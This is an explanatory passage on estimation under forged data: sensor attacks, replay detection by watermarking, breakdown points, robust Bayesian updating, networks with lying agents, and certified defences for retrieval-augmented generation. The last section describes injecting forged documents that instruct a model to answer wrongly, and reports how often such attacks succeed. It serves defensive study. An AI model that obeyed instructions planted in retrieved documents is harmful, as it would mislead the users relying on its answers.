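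The state of such a system is a list of numbers that describes its condition, such as a car's position and speed. A system is observable if a controller that knows the equations can work out the state from a series of sensor readings. A car travelling at constant speed is observable with only a position sensor, because two successive positions also give the speed, but not with only a speed sensor, because speed readings don't determine where the car started.

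Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, call a system *k*-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any *k* sensors. Earlier researchers had used this idea to determine when a controller can recover a system's exact state while an attacker makes up to *k* sensors report anything, if the controller doesn't know which ones. Without noise, the controller can do this if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*k* sensors.

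The number is 2*k* because the controller has to rule out a second state that also explains the readings. Suppose two states both explain them, each with its own set of *k* attacked sensors. Together the two sets contain at most 2*k* sensors, and the remaining sensors are unattacked in both explanations. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they aren't, two different states can produce the same readings on those sensors, and an attacker can forge *k* of the others so that both states fit all the readings equally well.

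If a tank has identical thermometers, each of which is enough to give the temperature, the condition requires at least 2*k* + 1 of them, so that one is left after removing 2*k*. With three thermometers and at most one forged reading, readings of 70, 70 and 95 degrees mean that the tank is at 70, because the two 70s cannot both be forged. With only two thermometers, reading 70 and 95, either reading could be forged, so the tank's temperature cannot be determined from them.

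Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. If the two thermometers disagree, the agent can tell that something is wrong, which is enough to prevent false reassurance. But if the agent fails closed, meaning that it stops when a check is inconclusive, an attacker who controls one thermometer can stop it at any time by making the readings disagree.

Whether the theorem's condition holds depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. If the car has one position sensor and ten speed sensors, an attacker who controls the position sensor can add 100 metres to every reading, and the false positions will still agree with all ten speeds. Removing that sensor makes the position unobservable, so this set of eleven sensors can't tolerate an attack on even one, while a set of three position sensors can. The condition requires the attacker to control fewer than half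 of the sensors, a limit that also appears in other kinds of estimation, but that alone doesn't guarantee that it holds.

Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, proved a broader version in which the attacker can also change the commands sent to motors and valves. If up to *r* commands and *s* sensors are under attack, the controller must be able to recover the state even with any 2*s* sensors removed and any 2*r* commands unknown.

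Even when the condition holds, finding the sensors that aren't under attack can take a lot of computation. A direct search tries every possible set of attacked sensors, which is 593,775 sets if 6 of 30 sensors are under attack. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues use a logic solver to rule out many sets at once, and this method worked on large systems in their simulations.

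### How noise weakens the guarantee

Real thermometers rarely agree exactly. If three of them show 70.4, 69.1 and 71.5 degrees, one reading might be forged or all three might be genuine. A rule that requires two identical readings would fail on these readings even without an attacker.

Averaging readings over time makes a constant spoofed offset easier to detect, because averaging reduces random errors but leaves the offset unchanged. If each reading has a typical error of 1 degree and the tank's temperature is constant, the average of 100 readings has a typical error of only 0.1 degrees. An attacker who adds 1.5 degrees to every reading will then stand out, but an offset of 0.05 degrees will not, because it is smaller than the remaining error.

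*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) applies the same principle to systems that change over time. For each set of sensors that might be unattacked, its method runs a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine noisy readings with a model's predictions. It accepts the set if the readings from each sensor in it stay close enough to the filter's estimate over a long period. The accepted set may still include an attacked sensor, but only one whose false readings do little damage.

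The guarantee now limits the controller's average error instead of ensuring that it recovers the exact state. Over a long enough period, the average squared error will, with high probability, be almost as low as if the controller had lost the *k* sensors that matter most to its estimate. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker could set those sensors' readings to zero and destroy their information. Because the guarantee covers only an average, it doesn't rule out a brief large error, which might be enough for an attacker to make an agent brake or open a valve.

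The theory also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and limits how far any reading can move the estimate. If the model predicts 70 degrees and the limit is 2, a reading of 95 moves that sensor's estimate only to 72. Under certain conditions on the sensors and the noise, the limit keeps the error within a fixed bound, though not at zero.

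The limit also applies to genuine readings. If the tank really did jump to 95 degrees, a change not included in the model, the estimate would need 13 updates to catch up. A higher limit would shorten the delay but give the attacker more influence over the estimate.

### Why replayed readings look normal

All of these methods need some genuine sensor readings. An attacker who takes over the connection between the sensors and the controller can forge every reading at once. The attacker doesn't need to understand the equations to do this convincingly, because replaying recorded readings is enough.

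Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It recorded normal readings and replayed them to the plant's monitoring systems while it interfered with the machines. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had published an analysis of this kind of attack in 2009. In the abstract of a *TRUST Security Seminar* talk on the work, Sinopoli compares the attack to intruders recording a security video and replaying it during a break-in.

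A standard detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from the predictions. A recording from the same plant follows the same equations and contains the same kind of noise as live readings. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) points out that readings recorded while the plant was running steadily are statistically correct and can get past such detectors. They are about as probable under a replay as in normal operation, so the likelihood ratio from the earlier sections is about 1.

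A replay may still be detectable when it starts, because the controller's current estimate won't quite match the recording. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), this mismatch dies away in some systems as the controller adjusts to the recorded readings, and the standard detector is then useless. In other systems the mismatch grows until the detector catches any replay that lasts long enough.

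### Exposing a replay with a secret signal

Mo and Sinopoli's solution, known as physical watermarking, distinguishes live sensor readings from replayed recordings. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands. A recording can be detected because it contains the plant's responses to old changes instead of the current ones.

In a simplified version, the controller of a tank randomly turns the heater slightly up or down every minute, which moves the next temperature reading by *d* degrees in the same direction. Without these nudges, the readings vary randomly around their normal value with a standard deviation of *σ*. The controller subtracts the normal value from each reading, reverses the sign of the result if the nudge before it was downwards, and averages the results over *N* readings.

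If the readings are live, the average will be close to *d*. If they are a replay, the old responses have nothing to do with the new nudges and the average will be close to zero. In either case, chance typically moves the average by about *σ*/√*N*. For the difference between live and replayed readings to be four times this amount, the controller needs

$$N = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

readings. The table shows what this means at one reading a minute.

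| Size of nudge, *d*/*σ* | Increase in the temperature's variance | Readings needed | Time to detect a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 6,400 | 4.4 days |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,600 | 27 hours |
| 0.2 | 4% | 400 | 6.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 25% | 64 | about 1 hour |

Even a tiny nudge eventually exposes a replay, but halving the nudge quadruples the detection time. An attacker who can wreck the tank in two hours will do so before being detected at every nudge size in the table except the largest.

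To detect replay attacks with a secret signal, the controller must constantly disturb the system it is supposed to keep steady, even if no attack ever comes. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between detecting replays and controlling the plant well. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) frames it as maximizing the chance of detection for a fixed loss of performance. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for linear systems with a standard performance measure, where the best underlying control rule stays the same however strong the secret signal is. For nonlinear systems, *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far the signal can push the plant's output from its usual course.

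The signal also has to stay secret. An attacker who can read the controller's commands and knows the plant's equations can calculate how the plant should respond and forge exactly those readings. Researchers in this field take attackers with that much access seriously. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, proposes detection methods in which the defender acts on the system, because passive monitoring can fail against attackers who know the model and control some of the system's channels.

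The alarm shows that the readings are false but doesn't reveal the actual state of the plant. The controller can then either shut the plant down or keep running it without reliable readings. A saboteur who wants the plant to stop could therefore replay old sensor readings to set off the alarm.

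## Breakdown points: how many forged observations an estimate survives

When genuine readings differ, an agent has to combine all its readings into a single estimate without knowing which are forged.

Suppose nine sensors rate a hazard, with genuine readings of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The mean and the median (the middle reading in sorted order) are both 6. If an attacker changes the 2 to 1,000, the mean rises to about 117, but the median rises only to 7.

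The breakdown point describes this difference. It is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis and the version for finite samples to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. For an estimate *T* and a set *x* of *n* readings, the finite-sample breakdown point is

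$$\varepsilon^*(T,x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{x'} |T(x') - T(x)| = \infty\Big\}$$

where *x*′ ranges over all sets that differ from *x* in at most *k* readings.

For the mean, *k* is 1, because raising one of the *n* readings by *d* raises the mean by *d*/*n*, and the attacker can make *d* as large as they like. The breakdown point is therefore 1/*n*. It falls as more readings are collected, because an attacker still needs to forge only one, even among a million.

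The median of nine readings is the fifth when they are sorted. If the attacker replaces four, five genuine readings remain, and the fifth reading can't lie above or below all of them, so the median stays within their range. If the attacker replaces five and sets them all to the same huge number, that number becomes the median. The breakdown point is therefore 5/9, and for *n* readings it is (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by *n*. The table gives the possible range of each estimate for the nine hazard readings.

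| Readings replaced | Possible median | Possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 to 7 | no limit |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | no limit |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | no limit |
| 4 | 2 to 10 | no limit |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

### Why one half is the ceiling

No estimate that shifts with the data has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimate shifts with the data if adding 10 to every reading also raises the estimate by 10.

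Adding a large number *L* to the last three of six genuine readings gives set A, and subtracting *L* from the first three instead gives set B. An attacker who controls three of the six sensors could produce either set. Every reading in A is *L* higher than in B, so the estimate, which shifts with the data, is also *L* higher for A. At least one of the two estimates must therefore be *L*/2 or more away from the estimate for the genuine readings. Because *L* has no limit, three forged readings out of six are always enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007) give this proof in general form in *The Breakdown Point*.

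Good data can sometimes be told from bad even when more than half the data is bad, contrary to a common informal explanation that the statistician David Tyler mentions in a comment on the 2005 paper. Davies and Gather point out that if a few data points lie very close to a straight line, a suitable method may find them even when 99% of the data is random noise. However, an attacker can also put the forged points on a line.

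A higher breakdown point isn't always better. An estimate that ignores the data and always returns 6 has a breakdown point of 1, and so does one that an agent confines to a known range. In one of Davies and Gather's examples, a method limits its answer to between −*n* and *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. It never breaks down in the formal sense, but with a thousand data points an attacker may be able to move it to 1,000.

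### Beliefs that break and beliefs that can't

An agent's belief about a quantity is a probability distribution, covering both its best guess and how sure it is. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) extends the breakdown point to such beliefs. Its posterior breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must replace to move the posterior (the belief after updating) arbitrarily far from where it would have been.

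An agent that updates its belief by assuming bell-curve errors is as vulnerable to forged readings as one that takes the mean. Suppose it expects a tank to be at its normal temperature, give or take 1 degree, and reads *n* thermometers that each have a typical error of 1 degree. Its updated belief is a bell curve centred on the sum of the readings, in degrees above normal, divided by *n* + 1. With nine thermometers, raising one reading by 100 degrees moves the centre by 10 degrees. The standard deviation stays at 0.32 degrees, because in this model it depends only on the number of readings, so the agent is as confident as before in a temperature that is 10 degrees wrong.

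In this model, a reading pulls the belief towards itself with a force proportional to its distance, so a reading far enough away outweighs all the others. Marusic and colleagues study beliefs that replace the squared error with another loss, a measure of how badly a candidate value fits a reading. One of their main examples is a loss that Huber introduced in 1964. If *x* is the distance between the reading and the candidate value, it is

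$$\rho_c(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le c \\ c|x| - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 & \text{if } |x| > c \end{cases}$$

The belief in each candidate value *θ* is then proportional to

$$\text{prior}(\theta) \times \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_c(x_i - \theta)\Big)$$

The slope of the loss, which statisticians call the score, measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. Here it never exceeds *c*, however far away the reading is. If fewer than half of the readings are forged, the combined pull of the genuine ones can always be stronger.

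Marusic and colleagues prove that for any symmetric, convex loss with a bounded score, the breakdown point depends on the prior.

| Prior | Posterior breakdown point |
|---|---|
| Uninformative (all values equally plausible) | exactly 1/2 |
| Tails that fall off exponentially | at least 1/2, approaching 1/2 as data accumulate |
| Tails that fall off faster, such as a bell curve | none, since no number of forged readings breaks the belief |

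A prior with exponential tails pulls the estimate toward its center with constant strength, which matters less as more readings arrive. A bell-curve prior pulls harder the farther the estimate is from its center, so at some distance it outweighs the readings even when all nine are forged.

But a belief that can't break can still move a long way. Suppose the loss is the plain distance |*x*|, the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker forges all nine readings and sets them extremely high. The formula then gives a bell curve centred at 9, nine prior standard deviations from where it started. With 100 forged readings, the centre moves to 100.

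Some losses also rule out breakdown. Tukey's biweight, a popular choice in robust statistics, stops growing beyond a certain distance, so moving a reading still further away has no extra effect. If the loss never exceeds *C*, the average size of *θ* under the updated belief after *n* readings is at most *e*²ⁿᶜ times its average size under the prior. This bound is always finite, so the belief can't break, but for nine readings and *C* = 1 it is about 66 million times the prior's average.

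Marusic and colleagues call this undesirable because such a belief can't signal a catastrophic failure. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (Gagnon and Desgagné, 2026) defends the biweight, provided that the prior is a proper probability distribution. It reanalyses an experiment on how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The ordinary model gave a slope of −0.61, while the biweight gave −0.41, close to the ordinary model's result without the outliers. A model with very heavy tails should also have played down the outliers, but they still influenced its result.

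The biweight suits botched measurements because they don't adapt to the method of analysis. But an attacker who knows that distant readings have little effect will place the forged ones closer in. If most readings are forged and the agent's belief still looks reasonable, the agent has no reason to suspect it.

Limiting the influence of extreme readings can cause errors even without an attacker. Waiting times, for example, usually include many short waits and a few long ones. A robust method may treat the genuine long waits as outliers and overestimate how often events occur. Marusic and colleagues show that correcting the loss function removes this bias, while adding more data does not.

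### Capping the weight of each report

One forged report can decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether a software update is safe, if its likelihood ratio is large enough, even though the answer is not a number that can be moved arbitrarily far. Suppose an update's prior odds of being safe are 4, and three genuine scans return "unsafe". The odds fall to 0.044, a probability of 4%. The agent then finds a forged audit, which it considers 1,000 times more probable if the update is safe than if it is unsafe. The odds rise to 44, a probability of 98%, and the agent installs the update. If it had capped every likelihood ratio at 8, the odds would have risen only to 0.35 and the agent would have stopped.

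Huber showed in 1965 that the best defence against a worst-case forger is a test that caps likelihood ratios above and below. In his model, each report is genuine with probability 1 − *e*, and otherwise the attacker chooses it. The attacker does best by making safe and unsafe updates look as alike as possible. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the optimal test assumes this worst case, however many reports there are. Under that assumption, the likelihood ratios are the original ones with the caps applied.

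*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives Huber's formulas. For the scanner in the update example, with its pass rates of 80% and 10%, they work out as

$$\text{upper cap} = \frac{0.8(1-e)}{0.1(1-e)+e}, \qquad \text{lower cap} = \frac{0.2(1-e)+e}{0.9(1-e)}$$

The worst forger reports "safe" for unsafe updates and "unsafe" for safe ones. This forger is worse than the one in the earlier formula, who always reported "safe", so the caps are tighter. The last column shows how many "safe" reports in a row it takes to raise a doubtful update's probability of being safe from 0.2 to the installation threshold of 0.9.

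| Share of forged reports, *e* | Ratio of "safe" | Ratio of "unsafe" | "Safe" reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 85 |

At *e* = 7/17, or about 0.41, both ratios reach 1. The attacker can then make the scanner return "safe" equally often for safe and unsafe updates, so no number of scans can tell them apart. The same calculation gives *e* = 1/2 for a perfect scanner. An imperfect scanner fails at a smaller *e* because its own errors already make its results for safe and unsafe updates more alike.

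These numbers apply when the attacker forges each report independently, not when the attacker controls the whole scanner. The agent also needs to know *e*. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015) argues that nobody can estimate *e* from the data without knowing what forged reports look like, and proposes a test in which each observation counts as one yes-or-no vote.

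A second difficulty is that Huber assumed the honest error rates were known exactly. An agent that estimates them from past examples may never have seen a particular kind of report for an unsafe update. Its estimated likelihood ratio for that report is then infinite. According to *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Huber's formulas no longer produce a meaningful test in that case.

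### Taking the median of several beliefs

An agent can divide its observations into groups and form a separate belief from each, instead of limiting the effect of each observation. *Robust and scalable Bayes via a median of subset posterior measures* (Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues, 2014) combines such beliefs by taking a median of whole distributions. One version is the geometric median, the distribution whose total distance from all the group beliefs is smallest. A group that contains a forged observation may produce an absurd belief, but the median stays close to the truth with high probability if few enough groups are affected. The main theorem allows fewer than a third of the groups to be affected, and an extension allows fewer than half.

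The method tolerates a limited share of bad groups, but forging a tiny share of the data can be enough to exceed that limit. Suppose an agent splits 900 readings into nine groups of 100. An attacker who places one forged reading in each of five groups can spoil a majority of the beliefs with 0.6% of the data, while the plain median of the 900 readings would survive 449 forged ones. The guaranteed breakdown point falls towards zero as the groups grow larger. Using more groups raises it, but each belief then rests on less evidence.

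The method improves on the plain median because it works for many statistical models and lets separate computers process the groups. But the combined belief tends to be too uncertain because each group contains only part of the data. With nine groups, its standard deviation is about three times as large as it should be. Minsker and colleagues correct this by counting every observation in a group nine times.

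How the agent forms the groups also matters. If all the forged readings come from one supplier, and the agent knows who supplied each reading, it can confine the forgeries to one group by grouping the readings by supplier. Shuffling the data would instead spread them over most of the groups.

Minsker and Yao (2022), in *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference*, combine the groups earlier in the calculation. For each candidate value, they average the evidence within each group, combine the averages with a rule similar to Huber's loss, and form one belief from the result. With enough honest data, this belief is practically the same as the ordinary one. Its error stays limited as long as the number of forged observations is below a fixed fraction of the number of groups. The theorem doesn't specify that fraction, so an agent can't use it to calculate how many forgeries it can tolerate.

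### When two forged readings out of nine are enough

A breakdown point shows when an attacker can move an estimate without limit, but to change an agent's decision, the attacker only has to move the estimate past a threshold. Suppose the agent stops if the median of its nine hazard readings exceeds 7. The genuine readings from 2 to 10 have a median of 6, so it should continue. If an attacker replaces the 2 and the 3 with 100, the readings become

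4, 5, 6, 7, **8**, 9, 10, 100, 100

The median is now 8, and the agent stops for no good reason.

False reassurance takes just as little effort. If the genuine readings run from 5 to 13, the median is 9 and the agent should stop. The attacker replaces the 12 and the 13 with 0:

0, 0, 5, 6, **7**, 8, 9, 10, 11

The median of 7 doesn't exceed the threshold, so the agent continues. In both cases two forged readings are enough, although moving the median arbitrarily far takes five.

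Testing whether the median exceeds 7 amounts to checking whether most readings do. In the first example, three genuine readings already exceed 7, so the attacker needs only two more for a majority. In a sample of 1,000 where 450 genuine readings are above the threshold, forging 51 of the others, about 5% of the sample, gives the attacker a majority.

The forged readings don't have to be extreme. Two readings of 8 would have forced the same stop as the two readings of 100, and no outlier test would have flagged them. If the sensors can't show more than 10, the median also loses its advantage over the mean for this decision, because both estimates survive one forged reading and fail at two. Changing one reading from 2 to 10 raises the mean to only 6.9, but changing the 3 to 10 as well raises it to 7.7.

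Capping likelihood ratios doesn't prevent this either. At *e* = 0.1, replacing one "unsafe" report with a "safe" one multiplies the agent's odds by 3.8/0.35, or about 11. The agent stops at odds of 1 and installs at odds of 9, so a single replacement can turn a stop into an installation.

An agent can protect itself by checking whether forged readings could have changed its decision. Replacing two of nine readings moves the median by at most two places in the ordered list. If the agent sees the readings with two values of 100 and assumes that at most two are forged, it can infer that the genuine median lies between the third and seventh readings, which are 6 and 10. The threshold of 7 falls inside that range, so the agent should look for more evidence. If all nine genuine readings had been between 3 and 5, an attacker would have needed five forged readings to stop the agent, and the breakdown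 point would have been an accurate guide.

Discarding outliers before taking the median can create a new weakness. A common rule measures how far each reading is from the median and uses the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, as the normal spread. Davies and Gather's 2007 paper gives a set of eleven readings for which this measure fails after a single change:

1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9

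The median is 1.3 and the spread is 0.2. If an attacker changes the 1.0 to 1.3, six of the eleven readings are identical and the spread drops to zero. Before the change, an agent that discards readings more than three spreads from the median keeps all eleven. Afterwards it discards the five that differ from 1.3, all of them genuine. Without repeated values, the attacker would have to change five readings to break this measure of spread. Repeated values are common when sensors round their output or when reports use a short rating scale.

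### Networks in which some agents lie

Agents often also learn from other agents' reports, and an attacker may control some of the senders. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, study a network of agents trying to find out which of several hypotheses is true. Each agent makes its own observations, which may not be enough to tell all the hypotheses apart.

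Every agent keeps a private belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule using only its own observations, and a shared belief, which it sends to its neighbours. In the basic version, the agent's new shared belief in a hypothesis is the lowest of its private belief, its previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs. The agent then rescales its shared beliefs so that they add up to 1. If an agent can rule out a false hypothesis by itself, its private belief in that hypothesis gradually falls towards zero, and taking the minimum spreads that low value through the network.

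One liar can exploit the minimum by reporting zero belief in the true hypothesis. To prevent this, each agent discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest neighbouring beliefs in each hypothesis, where *f* is the largest number of liars it expects among its neighbours. It then takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its private belief. An agent with fewer than 2*f* + 1 neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own observations.

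For example, suppose an update is safe, and an agent privately gives that a probability of 0.6. Four honest neighbours report 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and a liar reports 0. Under the basic rule, the agent's belief that the update is safe would drop to zero. With *f* = 1, the agent discards the lowest and highest reports, 0 and 0.8, and the minimum of what remains is its own 0.6. For the hypothesis that the update is unsafe, it discards the liar's 1 and the lowest report, 0.2, which leaves a minimum of 0.25. After rescaling, its belief that the update is safe is 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71.

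After this filtering, every remaining value comes from an honest neighbour or falls between two honest values. Dishonest neighbours can still influence the result, but they can't push it outside the range of the honest values. This holds even if they know the whole system, work together and send different false values to different neighbours.

The guarantee requires enough informed agents and enough connections. For any two hypotheses, every group of agents who can't tell them apart from their own observations must include at least one member who receives reports from at least 2*f* + 1 agents outside the group. If any agent can't distinguish two hypotheses from its own observations, at least 2*f* + 1 others must therefore be able to, which is also the number of identical thermometers needed to correct *f* forged readings. A computer can check these conditions efficiently.

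Mitra and colleagues prove that, if these conditions hold, every honest agent's belief in the true hypothesis approaches 1 with probability 1, and its belief in each false hypothesis shrinks exponentially. The guaranteed speed is much lower than in a network without liars, where every agent eventually rejects a false hypothesis at least as fast as the best-informed agent could alone. When some agents may be lying, the guaranteed speed is only that of the worst-informed honest agent who can reject the hypothesis at all.

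Suppose the update is safe, and one honest agent uses a weak scanner that passes 60% of safe updates and 40% of unsafe ones, while the other informed agents use the usual scanner. At the guaranteed long-run rates, the belief that the update is unsafe falls a thousandfold in about 5 rounds without liars and about 85 with them. The network may learn faster in practice. But the theorem doesn't limit how wrong an agent's belief can be after a given number of rounds, so an agent that has to decide early can still be fooled.

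Earlier methods needed far more computation. *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) gives two rules. In the first, an agent examines every group of a certain size among the beliefs it has, which means about 14 million groups per round with 30 beliefs, three hypotheses and up to two liars. The second avoids this by comparing hypotheses in pairs. Mitra and colleagues' rule only has to sort the neighbours' beliefs for each hypothesis.

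The theorem assumes that honest agents make genuine observations and know their error rates. An honest agent that reads a forged web page may pass on a false belief just as a liar would, so that agent has to count towards *f*. If many agents read the same forged page, it can therefore push *f* past the limit without the attacker controlling any of them. An attacker can also exceed the limit by joining the network under many names, which is called a Sybil attack.

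## Robust aggregation of retrieved documents

Answers in words have no order, so an agent can't take their median as it can with nine sensor readings. If some documents name Everest as the highest mountain and others name Fuji, no answer lies halfway between them. Counting votes is also difficult, because a program that compares text would treat "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" as three candidates with one vote each, even though they are the same answer.

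An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt and leaves the model to combine them. A forged document can affect how the model reads the others, for instance through a false statement that they are out of date. It can therefore determine the answer no matter how many genuine documents surround it, much as one extreme reading can shift a mean.

### Answering from each document separately

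In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the first defence against such forgeries that comes with a proof. Their method, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved documents into groups of one or more and has the model answer the question from each group separately, so a forged document can corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG can then combine the answers in two ways.

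One way to combine the answers is to count how many contain each keyword. A document that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times therefore has no more influence than one that mentions it once. The software keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and gives them to the model, without the documents, to write the final answer.

The other method combines the groups while the model writes its answer. At each step, the model uses each group separately to give every possible next token a probability, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. Since a probability is at most 1, no group can add more than 1 to a token's total. This limits each group's influence, much as Huber's loss limits that of each reading.

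Because of these limits, a defender can calculate the worst answer that a given number of forged documents could produce, whatever they contain. If that answer is acceptable, the question has a robustness certificate, a proof that the output stays acceptable for every attack within a stated limit. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence. Xiang and colleagues prefer such proofs to tests with known attacks because defences that passed earlier tests have often failed against stronger attacks.

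On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had certificates for 38%. For about a third of the questions, it was right but had no certificate, so a forged document might still have made it wrong. An undefended system answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. Known attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for, succeeding about 10% of the time against RobustRAG and over 90% of the time against the undefended system. Most of the tests allowed only one forged document among ten.

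Reading documents separately makes it harder to answer questions that require combining them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared RobustRAG with an undefended system in the absence of an attack, using three small open models. RobustRAG's accuracy was 16–21 percentage points lower on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, but only 6–11 points lower on Natural Questions, a set of Google users' queries. On a third set, it was sometimes higher.

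No method of combining answers can help if the forged documents outnumber the genuine ones that contain the answer. Genuine but irrelevant documents don't count. If only three genuine documents out of ten contain the answer, two forged documents are outnumbered, but three would equal them in number.

### Finding the largest set of documents that agree

A few keywords are a poor basis for a long answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the separate answers to decide which documents to trust, then lets the model read those documents in full. The method has four steps.

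1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The software drops any document for which the reply is "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that they contradict each other, the software draws a line between the two documents on a graph.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents in the search results.
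4. The model answers the question again from the chosen documents together.

In the paper's example with five documents, two sets tie for largest: documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. The software chooses the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. The reasoning is that search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom.

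Finding the largest set is quick for short lists. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets and twenty have about a million, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds. Generating the extra answers takes longer than this search. With ten documents and Mistral-7B, a typical question took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17.

The first guarantee assumes that the contradiction checker never makes a mistake. In that case, if fewer than half of the documents are forged, the chosen set is exactly the honest ones. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent set with more than half of the total. A consistent set that includes a forged document can't include any honest ones, because the forged document contradicts all of them. Such a set therefore has less than half of the total. The median has the same limit of one half.

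The second guarantee allows for mistakes, but only if at most one fifth of the documents are forged. It also assumes that there are enough documents and that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. Let *h* be the number of honest documents and *μ* a number between 0 and 1/2. The probability that the checker sees a contradiction between two honest answers must be below *μ*/*h*. The probability that it misses one between an honest and a forged answer must be below

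$$\frac{(1-\mu)h-1}{(1+\delta)\,\mathrm{e}\,h}$$

where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms and *δ* is a small positive number. The chance that the chosen set contains a forged document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The proof works because a few false alarms remove only a few honest documents from the largest set, leaving at least (1 − *μ*)*h* of them. A forged document could get into a set of that size only if the checker missed its contradictions with many honest documents at once.

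With ten documents, two of them forged, and *μ* = 1/4, the guarantee holds if the checker raises false alarms on at most about 3% of honest pairs and misses at most about 23% of real contradictions. With a hundred documents, twenty of them forged, the limit on misses rises to 27%, but the limit on false alarms drops to 0.3%. Adding documents therefore strengthens the guarantee only if the checker also gets better at recognising that honest answers agree.

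The checker that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests use other texts and a slightly different task, so the scores don't directly give the error rates in the theorem. But error rates of 9% and 30% would be outside the theorem's limits for the ten documents above, whatever the value of *μ*.

The method may perform better than its theorem guarantees. In simulations with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%, forged documents almost never entered the largest set until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were forged.

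RobustRAG certifies the answer to a particular question, whatever the forged documents contain. ReliabilityRAG guarantees only that the documents it chooses are not forged, and this guarantee depends on error rates that a new kind of forgery could change.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues gave three models ten documents per question, one of which contained an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 questions from Natural Questions, by the forged document's rank.

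| Model | Defence | No attack | Forged document at the top | Forged document at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| | RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| | RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | none | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
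| | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG lost 3–6 points of accuracy when the forged document was at the top of the list and at most 2 when it was at the bottom. RobustRAG lost even less with the document at the top, but it was less accurate to begin with. The gap in accuracy between the two defences was larger for long answers. In one test, GPT-4o mini wrote short biographies and another model scored them out of 100. With no defence, the score fell from 81 to 10 when a forged document was at the bottom of the list. With ReliabilityRAG it fell from 80 to 79, and with RobustRAG it stayed at 61. The three language models tested are all small and no longer current.

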